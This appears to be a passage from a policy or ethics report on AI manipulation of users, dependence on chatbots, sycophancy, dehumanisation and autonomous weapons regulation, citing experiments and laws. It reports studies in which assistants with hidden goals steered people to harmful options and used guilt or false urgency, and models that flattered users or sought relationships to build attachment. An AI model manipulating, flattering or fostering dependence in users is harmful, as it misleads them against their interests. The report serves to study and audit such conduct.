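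An assistant can also manipulate people who have asked it for advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people invented problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or resolving a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three assistants for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The first assistant tried to help. The second had instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and earned points for succeeding. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

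In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the helpful one. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the second assistant and 35.8% for the helpful one, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large either way. In the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made little difference to how often people changed their minds, which suggests that a company could cause this harm just by giving its assistant the wrong goal. At least three-quarters of participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful.

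These results are good evidence of manipulation because the assistants' aim was hidden and people thought the advice was in their own interests. The results are weaker evidence of how the assistants succeeded, since some may have just made a good case for a bad product. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

### Experiments that mostly show persuasion

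*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and canvassers by 7p.

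The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Giving people a lot of relevant information is persuasion. In the experiments, however, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied. A system could therefore deceive people while appearing to reason with them. The experiments do not show how many people changed their minds because of something false.

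The AI's influence on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring for political beliefs, which people can revise, but a borrower who has signed a five-year contract is still bound by it after she stops believing what the assistant told her.

Google DeepMind's evaluation of its own Gemini 3 Pro came closer to testing manipulation. In the study, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to a model with a covert goal, which was instructed either to use manipulative tactics or to avoid deceiving them. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

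In the policy conversations, the model instructed to be manipulative used at least one of eight listed tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies. The model without those instructions did so in 8.8%. Yet the two models often changed people's beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts, and appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change.

Akbulut and colleagues showed that the model attempts manipulation and changes people's minds, but not that the manipulation causes the change, which is why they call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy". Auditors should therefore count tactics and measure outcomes separately. HumanAgencyBench's test of value manipulation only counts tactics, because its users are simulated. Auditors should also test in each country where people will use the system, since results from India differed significantly from the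 British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### A test procedure

For the loan assistant, an auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Before collecting any data, write down which kinds of influence the assistant must not use. These might include false statements about cost, appeals to shame, invented deadlines and favouring a lender because of its commission.
2. Assign people at random to the site's assistant, a neutral version or a page of facts with no AI. The neutral version should have the same information but no stake in which loan people choose.
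3. Record which loan each person chooses and what she believes about it, such as which loan costs more in total. Search the conversations for the forbidden tactics.
4. Tell everyone about the commission, the total costs and how the assistant they used tried to influence them. Then ask whether they would make the same choice again.
5. Analyse vulnerable groups separately, and recruit enough of them for the results to mean something.

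Any assistant will change some people's choices, so without the neutral version the auditor could not tell whether the site's commercial aims made a difference. Prunkl's test of authenticity requires that people have a chance to reflect, and disclosure gives them that chance.

Vulnerable people are the hardest group to test. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, to protect them, and Google DeepMind left research on the exploitation of vulnerable populations for later. Both choices are understandable, but they leave little evidence about some of the people the AI Act's second ban is meant to protect. An auditor could include them more safely by using imaginary loans, explaining everything immediately afterwards and stopping if anyone becomes distressed.

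Using imaginary loans also makes it easier to test legally. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before they put a system on the market. Scientific research on people's responses to deceptive AI is exempt too. But the exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the site could not use it to try a manipulative assistant on paying customers.

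### A worked trial

Suppose 1,200 people take part, 400 in each group. The figures are invented.

| | Site's assistant | Neutral assistant | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the dearer loan | 168 (42%) | 120 (30%) | 112 (28%) |
| Knew which loan cost more in total | 244 (61%) | 328 (82%) | 320 (80%) |
| Chose the dearer loan and rejected it after disclosure | 67 | 18 | 17 |

The site's assistant raised the share of people choosing the more expensive loan by 12 percentage points compared with the neutral version. The 95% margin of error for this difference is 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 400 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400), or about 6.6 points, so the true effect is probably between 5 and 19 points. The 2-point difference between the neutral assistant and no AI is well within its margin of error of 6.3 points, so the neutral assistant may have had no effect.

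The other two rows make it unlikely that the 12-point shift came from honest persuasion, although some people do need lower monthly payments. People who used the site's assistant were much worse informed about the total cost. The assistant persuaded 48 more people to choose the more expensive loan, but once disclosure showed people how it worked, 101 of its users still wanted the loan, compared with 102 in the neutral group.

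Now suppose that 80 people in each group have recently missed a bill. Among them, 44 choose the more expensive loan with the site's assistant and 24 with the neutral one, a difference of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. Among everyone else, the difference is 9 points, with a margin of about 7. The assistant appears to affect people who have missed a bill more, but the gap between the two effects is 16 points, smaller than its margin of error of about 17. The auditor should not claim that these people are more susceptible until she has tested more of them, and halving a margin of error takes four times as many people.

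The trial also doesn't identify which tactic was responsible. If the conversations show that the assistant often misstated the total cost, the site can correct that and run the trial again. If every statement was accurate, the auditor should look at what the assistant left out or kept repeating.

### Would removing manipulation remove good advice?

People ask for advice because they want it to influence them. On the financial problems in Sabour and colleagues' study, the helpful assistant moved people to the best option in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative ones. A rule against changing users' minds would have prevented this helpful influence. It might also produce assistants that list facts but refuse to say that a loan is a bad idea, which would benefit the lender.

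The test avoids this by comparing the assistant with a neutral version that can also give advice, and by asking people afterwards what they think. If the neutral version persuaded 100 people to take the cheaper loan and 95 were still glad after disclosure, it would have had a lot of influence, but very little of that influence would count as manipulation.

However, neutrality is hard to achieve. In Sabour and colleagues' study, many people who used the helpful assistant still ended up making a harmful choice, possibly because of biases in the underlying model. The auditor should therefore check the neutral version's advice too, rather than assume it is right because nobody profits from it.

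Disclosure can also produce misleading results. Some people will reject a sensible loan because they dislike that someone tried to influence them, while others will defend a bad one to avoid admitting a mistake. Giving every group the same information about costs and commissions reduces this problem, but people who used the site's assistant will still have more reason to be annoyed. The auditor can compare their answers with an objective measure, such as whether they can afford the repayments.

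The objection is strongest when a person wants help overcoming a weakness. Someone trying to stop smoking might choose an assistant that uses her fear of illness, and might do better if it doesn't explain its technique every time she wants a cigarette. She can agree to this in advance, as long as she knows what kind of pressure to expect and can stop it whenever she likes, whereas the woman who needed a boiler had not agreed to any such pressure.

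## Preventing dependence and addiction

An assistant can be honest with a user and give her good advice, but still leave her worse off if she becomes unable to manage without the assistant. A test for manipulation could miss this because each conversation may be fine on its own. Dependence develops over weeks or months, so researchers have to follow people for that long. They also have to specify which kind of dependence they are looking for.

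### Reliance, lost skill, emotional dependence and addiction

Suppose the woman with the back injury starts using a chatbot to write to the benefits agency. Four different things could follow.

| Kind | How it might look | How well established for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reliance | The chatbot writes her letters, but she could write them herself | Well established and mostly harmless |
| Loss of skill | After a year, she can no longer tell what a good letter needs | Good evidence that students can learn less, weaker evidence that experienced workers get worse |
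| Emotional dependence | She talks to it every evening and is distressed when the service fails | It clearly happens, but researchers dispute how often and how much harm it does |
| Addiction | She cannot control her use and continues even though it is costing her her job | No recognised diagnosis, though individual cases are plausible |

Addiction is the least established of the four. The World Health Organization's manual of diseases recognises gambling and gaming disorders, and the American psychiatric manual recognises gambling disorder, but neither includes a diagnosis for chatbot use. A diagnosis of gaming disorder normally requires about a year of impaired control and serious harm to the person's life. Most chatbot trials last three or four weeks, which is too short to detect addiction in this sense even if it were common.

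Emotional dependence is easier to find. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which classifies the risks of relationships with AI companions, one participant was sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". That person may have been lonely before using the app, so the remark does not show that the app caused harm.

Not every attachment is a problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that people form real attachments to companion apps and can benefit from them. In one survey it cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to it than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. People also grow attached to pets, and few would call that a disorder. An attachment becomes dependence when someone finds it hard to cut back, or can do less without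 it.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known trial of emotional reliance comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one kind of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

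People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, showed more problematic use, and socialised less. But most participants showed little dependence, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

The trial cannot show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more or less. Lonely people may talk to it longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for changes during the trial. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average changes over the month could have come from the holidays or the weather.

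A later version of the trial's paper reports no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions. The March 2025 version had reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, once the analysis held time spent constant. However, people given a voice chatbot chose to talk for longer, so holding time constant compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users and undoes some of the randomisation.

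### A trial that varied the chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the chatbot's personality more directly by adjusting the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions. These ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

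People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but the advantage fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Even so, these versions made people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. They had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the AI less. The researchers compare this to the way addiction can separate wanting something from liking it. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a cold one. Among those who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

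This is good evidence that a chatbot's personality affects attachment, but it is not evidence of addiction. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to be a little sad when something ends. The most relationship-seeking version also produced less attachment than the moderate one, which is one way the comparison with addiction fails. That finding is not very reassuring, though, because the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the moderate version.

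### Relief from loneliness and what happens later

Companion apps can make people feel less lonely for a while. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had just talked to an AI companion had an average loneliness score of 25.6, against 36.9 in the control group. De Freitas, who worked on that research, reports that the relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. The relief was about as great as that from talking to a human stranger. But in another study he cites, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

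Some people may get much more than brief relief from companion apps. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened without it, but a rule that made such apps unavailable could do serious harm.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a non-AI group, which the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. For ten minutes a day over three weeks, 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games. Social health did not differ significantly between the two groups overall. But people who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, which could be good or bad. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

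The longest study is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more for companionship had lower wellbeing at the end, apparently because they spent less time with people. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but no correction can show what happened to the other 743. People might also have turned to companions because their lives were getting worse.

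A companion app can relieve loneliness for an evening or a week, but nobody has yet shown that it does so for a year. A trial that offered lonely people either a companion app or help meeting others, and followed both groups for a year, would be more useful than several more surveys.

### Sycophancy and the wish to come back

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement, in 11 AI models. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of the posts.

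Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. People who talked to the sycophantic one were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The final version of the study, published in *Science* (Cheng et al., 2026), includes three experiments and 2,405 participants.

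The comparison in the live experiment may exaggerate the effect. The researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified rather than stay neutral, so some of the difference may come from people resenting criticism. The experiment also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones over a longer period. In their three-week study of 1,364 Americans, participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Those with a sycophantic one ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The effect was small but appeared after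 only about ten conversations.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that gives customers what they choose will therefore tend to offer flattering chatbots, even if it doesn't intend to make anyone dependent.

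### Losing a skill, or never learning it

A 2025 study of doctors in Poland provided the first widely reported evidence that AI might erode an expert's skill. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI, before and after four centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% three months after.

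The doctors may have got used to the software pointing things out, but the study was observational, and other things changed too. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Detection was also only about 25% in the procedures that used AI, lower than before the centres introduced it. If lost skill were the whole explanation, we would expect the AI to have made up for it.

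The evidence from education is stronger because researchers assigned students at random. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey one of three ways to practise maths. Some had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books and notes, but 17% lower in an exam taken without it. Students with the hints scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the book group in the exam.

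Adults can also learn less when an AI helps them. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant did not make developers significantly faster. Some developers who asked the AI for explanations did well, so how people use it seems to matter.

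### When a lost skill matters

People have given up many skills, such as using a slide rule, without regret. A calculator is reliable, cheap and easy to replace, and someone who doubts its answer can check it on another. Losing a skill matters more when someone will sometimes have to work without the tool, when they need the skill to notice the tool's mistakes, or when they could not relearn the skill in time. Overseers of AI agents often meet all three conditions.

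The colonoscopy figures show how much the first condition can matter. Suppose AI raises detection by 4 percentage points when doctors use it, but having it available lowers detection by 6 points when they work without it. A hospital that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and uses AI in 950 of them would find adenomas in 38 more patients with the AI and in 3 fewer without it. If it used AI in only half, the figures would be 20 more and 30 fewer. The gains and losses balance when the hospital uses AI in 60% of procedures. This calculation assumes that the Polish decline was real and that AI caused it, but the reasoning applies to any tool that is available only some of the time.

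Some skills also matter because people value exercising them. A man who lets an assistant write every apology may send better apologies, but he stops working out what he did wrong. Dependence also affects beginners and experts differently. A doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies can probably regain lost skill with some practice, whereas a student who never learned algebra has no skill to regain and may not be able to tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong.

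### What designers can change

The developer's most important choice is probably which replies to reward in training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become too sycophantic, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had contributed. Kirk and colleagues found that people end up liking relationship-seeking chatbots less than their first impressions suggest. A developer could instead reward replies that users still endorse after a month. This should make people less dependent, but no published trial has shown that it does.

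Break reminders are popular with lawmakers, but there is little evidence that they work, and none of these trials tested one. A reminder after two or three hours of continuous use would also miss most of the people studied. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Reminders that the user is talking to a machine may also have little effect. The Decoder reports that in the *Science* study, telling people that a response came from an AI did not reduce the effect of sycophancy, and neither did a neutral, machine-like tone.

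Memory seems to affect users' attachment to chatbots less than one might expect. When Kirk and colleagues gave the model access to earlier conversations, people noticed, but the effect on attachment was mostly too small to detect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt increasingly understood even though the chatbot kept nothing from one session to the next. Removing memory would therefore take a useful feature away from users for little apparent benefit.

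Persona has a clearer effect, so a designer worried about dependence should start by removing claims of human feelings and experiences. But making the chatbot as cold as possible can hurt users. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Sudden changes can also hurt. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. A company that has let people become attached to a persona should warn them before changing it and, where it is safe, change it gradually.

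To maintain skills, the evidence supports practising without AI, or with AI that helps but doesn't give the answer. In the maths trial, the best test of this, hints prevented the harm but did not improve exam results over books and notes. A hospital could have doctors do some procedures without AI each week, but nobody has tested how many they would need to keep their skills, and those patients might lose the benefit of the software.

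Indirect evidence supports making companion apps easy to leave. Apps that resist goodbyes keep people talking, so removing those replies should at least shorten some conversations. De Freitas suggests that when a companion pretends to be distressed, users feel responsible for it, which gives them a reason to stay besides their own need for comfort. He wants others to test this hypothesis, and there is no evidence yet on whether an easier exit reduces dependence over months.

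### China's rules on human-like AI

China has the most extensive rules on emotional dependence. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks and reports that an official described the rules' aim as sound development and regulated use. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

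Under the draft that the regulator published in December 2025, providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives or to induce dependence. They would have to watch for signs of extreme emotion and dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if someone talked about suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and guardians could limit the minors' time. A company should check each of these provisions against the adopted text.

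Unlike break reminders, the ban on designing for dependence addresses the cause, but it is hard to enforce because a company can say it only wanted a likeable product. Monitoring users for dependence intrudes on their privacy, because the provider has to analyse their most private conversations, and in China the state may be able to get the results.

Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they break the rules. The rules' first visible effect came before any penalty. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached. Some users probably lost companions they were attached to, and such a sudden loss can cause distress.

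### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower. Governor Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the law applies to anyone who offers such a chatbot, not just its developer.

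Minors get extra protection. After every three hours of continuous use, the chatbot must remind them that it is an AI and that they should take a break, and operators must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for them, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. These duties apply when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a teenager who lies about her age may not be protected.

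An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use, but legislators removed that restriction. The law that passed is therefore mainly about suicide, sex and disclosure, and does little about dependence in adults.

The effect of such a law depends on which products it covers. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults, 68% of those who had used AI for companionship or emotional support used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used apps made for the purpose. California's definition depends partly on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, so it could cover some general assistants. A court may have to decide which ones.

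People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. There seem to be no reported judgments under the law yet, and operators don't have to start their annual reports on suicide prevention until July 2027. Ordinary lawsuits have had more visible results so far. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 after several families sued, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with some of them. Industry groups including TechNet have opposed a further bill on sexual content and minors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*.

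### The free-choice objection

Adults may reasonably ask why the state should regulate how they spend their evenings. A widower who talks to an AI companion for two hours a night harms nobody. He may know that it is a machine, prefer it to television and have no wish to meet new people. A pop-up telling him to take a break is patronizing, and if a rule led the company to withdraw the product, he would lose something he values.

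Supporters of regulation can reply that dependence weakens the ability to choose, so someone who keeps coming back does not necessarily want to. Kirk and colleagues' trial offers some evidence for this, because some participants grew sadder about leaving a chatbot while liking it less. But they were a minority, their symptoms were mild, and nobody can tell whether the widower is one of them just from how many hours he spends with a chatbot.

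For adults, the easiest rules to defend are therefore those that leave the choice with the user. An easy exit and a ban on guilt-tripping take nothing away from someone who wants to stay. A limit that a user sets in the morning and cannot remove until the next day lets him follow the preferences he has when he isn't lonely. Compulsory limits for all adults would need evidence of serious harm, which the trials do not provide.

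The case for stricter rules is stronger for children, who are still learning how to deal with people who disagree with them. In a 2025 American survey that De Freitas cites, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and a third had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. But some of them may have had no adult they could trust. On the day he signed the companion chatbot law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might keep minors from using such tools at all. Requiring a guardian's consent could also keep out the teenagers who most need to talk to someone, since their guardian may be the cause of their trouble. A law could let teenagers use a service without anyone's permission if the service is not made to seem like a friend and puts them in touch with a person when they are in danger.

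## Preventing dehumanisation

A service can treat people as things even if it is honest with them and leaves them fully independent. Suppose a care home lets software decide how many hours of help each resident gets, and nobody asks the residents what they need. A resident might get the right number of hours and still feel that the home had treated her as a thing.

Dehumanisation means treating or seeing a person as a thing or a data profile, not as someone owed respect. Critics of AI use the word to make three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

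| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A system treats people as data profiles | The software sets a resident's hours from her weight, age and number of falls | Proof that nothing she could say about herself would change the result |
| People see others as less human after dealing with machines | A carer who orders a talking robot about all day starts speaking to residents the same way | An experiment that assigns people to human-like AI at random, then measures how they treat others, preferably for months |
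| Machines displace relationships in which people recognise one another | The home buys talking companions and staff stop sitting with residents | Records of human contact before and after, compared with homes that did not buy them |

Whether a system treats people as data profiles does not depend on how they feel about it. One resident might be content with a numerical score, while another feels insulted by a careful human assessment. Experiments on people's reactions can't settle the moral question, but designers can use them to learn what people object to.

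### How people experience a machine's judgement

In 2020, David Newman and colleagues reported that people thought a personnel decision was less fair if an algorithm had made it than if a human had made the identical decision. People assumed that the algorithm had ignored context and qualities that are hard to put into numbers. The findings came from four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation.

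Patients have a similar worry. Chiara Longoni and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with about 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. People seemed to fear that a machine would overlook what was unique about them. Their resistance faded when the researchers described the AI as tailoring its advice to each patient. That is slightly worrying, because a company could change the description without changing the system.

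The kind of decision also matters. When Min Kyung Lee compared four management decisions in 2018, people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at assigning work and setting shifts, but less fair at hiring and at evaluating performance.

The largest field experiment is more favourable to machines. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those with a choice, 78% picked the AI. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. But humans still made every hiring decision, so the result does not show that people are happy for a machine to reject them. Some may also have picked the AI because it could interview them immediately.

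People sometimes prefer a machine's decision. Theo Araujo and colleagues gave 958 Dutch adults scenarios from the media, health care and the courts, and found that people often rated AI decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. In experiments by Florian Pethig and Julia Kroenung, women tended to prefer being evaluated by an algorithm to being evaluated by a man. Someone who expects prejudice may feel better treated by a system that does not know her sex, so an employer that can afford both kinds of evaluation has a good reason to let applicants choose.

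Sympathy seems to work differently from fairness. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, health professionals compared replies from ChatGPT and from doctors to 195 medical questions posted on Reddit. They rated 45% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic, against 5% of the doctors', although the doctors were volunteers who wrote much shorter answers. Matan Rubin and colleagues then tested whether the source matters when the quality is the same. In nine studies, they showed 6,282 people AI-written replies to their troubles and attributed some of the replies to a human. People found the replies more supportive when they thought a human had written them. People who want sympathy partly want somebody to have felt it, which better wording can't provide.

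### Whether human-like AI changes how people see each other

Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill have published the most direct evidence that humanlike machines can lead people to dehumanise others. Across five studies, people who encountered machines with apparent social and emotional skills credited those machines with something like a human mind. They then rated real people as less human and became more willing to mistreat employees. The effect did not appear when the machine had abilities that no human has, or when its skills were purely intellectual. This suggests designers could reduce the risk by making machines less like people.

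Being managed by software may have a similar effect. Armin Granulo and colleagues found that people managed by an algorithm were less motivated to help their co-workers, apparently because they had begun to see them more as objects.

By contrast, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found in six studies with 3,312 people that thinking about robot workers made people less prejudiced against other races and religions, because it reminded them what all humans have in common. Both results could be true if robots that seem alien draw people together but robots that seem nearly human lower people's idea of what a human is.

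Nearly all of this research measured reactions within minutes. The three-week Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall difference in social health. So there is reasonable evidence that human-like machines can briefly change how people regard others, but nobody has shown that living with such machines for years makes people crueller.

### Killing by sensor profile

Autonomous weapons are the extreme case of treating people as data profiles. In a March position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its software matches sensor data from its surroundings to a generalised target profile. The person who activated it cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will hit, or when and where.

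*Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023), from the Stop Killer Robots coalition, uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data, such as their weight, heat signature or way of moving. The coalition, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, places them at the severe end of a scale that also includes facial recognition by police and border guards.

The argument from dignity is that anyone who kills a person should at least recognise that a human life is at stake. A weapon cannot do this, because it is not alive and, as Human Rights Watch argues, cannot understand or respect the value of a life. The person who activated it did not know who would die. So the victim dies without anyone having considered him, which wrongs him even if he was a lawful target and a soldier would have shot him too. Like the argument about mercy, this one does not depend on how often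 the machine makes mistakes.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) separates dignity objections from those based on the limits of the technology. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, raised a technical objection on the opening day of the November talks, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The Geneva Conventions protect soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender, and she fears that the weapons will not be able to tell them from soldiers who are still fighting.

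However, it is hard to explain why the argument from dignity applies specially to autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that supporters of a ban have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider its victims as individuals either, and a soldier who sees his victim's face may feel only hatred. Sharkey (2018) reviews both sides and concludes that opponents should not rely on dignity alone, because autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but other weapons do too.

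### The reply that accurate weapons could spare lives

Suppose that soldiers attacking a group of targets would kill ten civilians, and autonomous weapons attacking the same targets would kill four. Using the weapons would save six people, and their claim to stay alive seems much stronger than anyone's claim to be considered by a human before being killed. A supporter of the dignity argument has to either accept those six deaths or allow the weapons.

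Russia made a version of this argument in September, according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate claimed that such weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures. Russia also wants to be free to build them.

The reply depends on the number of attacks as well as their accuracy. If cheap drones led an army to attack three times as often, four deaths would become 12, more than the original ten. According to WGCU, human rights groups also warn that cheap weapons could spread to terrorists and repressive police forces. A swarm of drones could, in theory, kill everyone carrying a poster. Greater accuracy would make such a weapon more useful to a repressive government, and more dangerous.

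The dignity argument is much stronger against weapons that target people than against those that shoot down missiles. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) suggests that ethical concerns could rule out anti-personnel systems and might limit the use of others. In a working paper for talks that began in August, ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

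A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect the people inside targeted tanks. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for such a ban but accepts that it would not be enough by itself.

### The November 2026 review conference

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Decisions need consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

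A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September. It contains agreed elements for a possible instrument, including a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk reduction and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

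The review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Government experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

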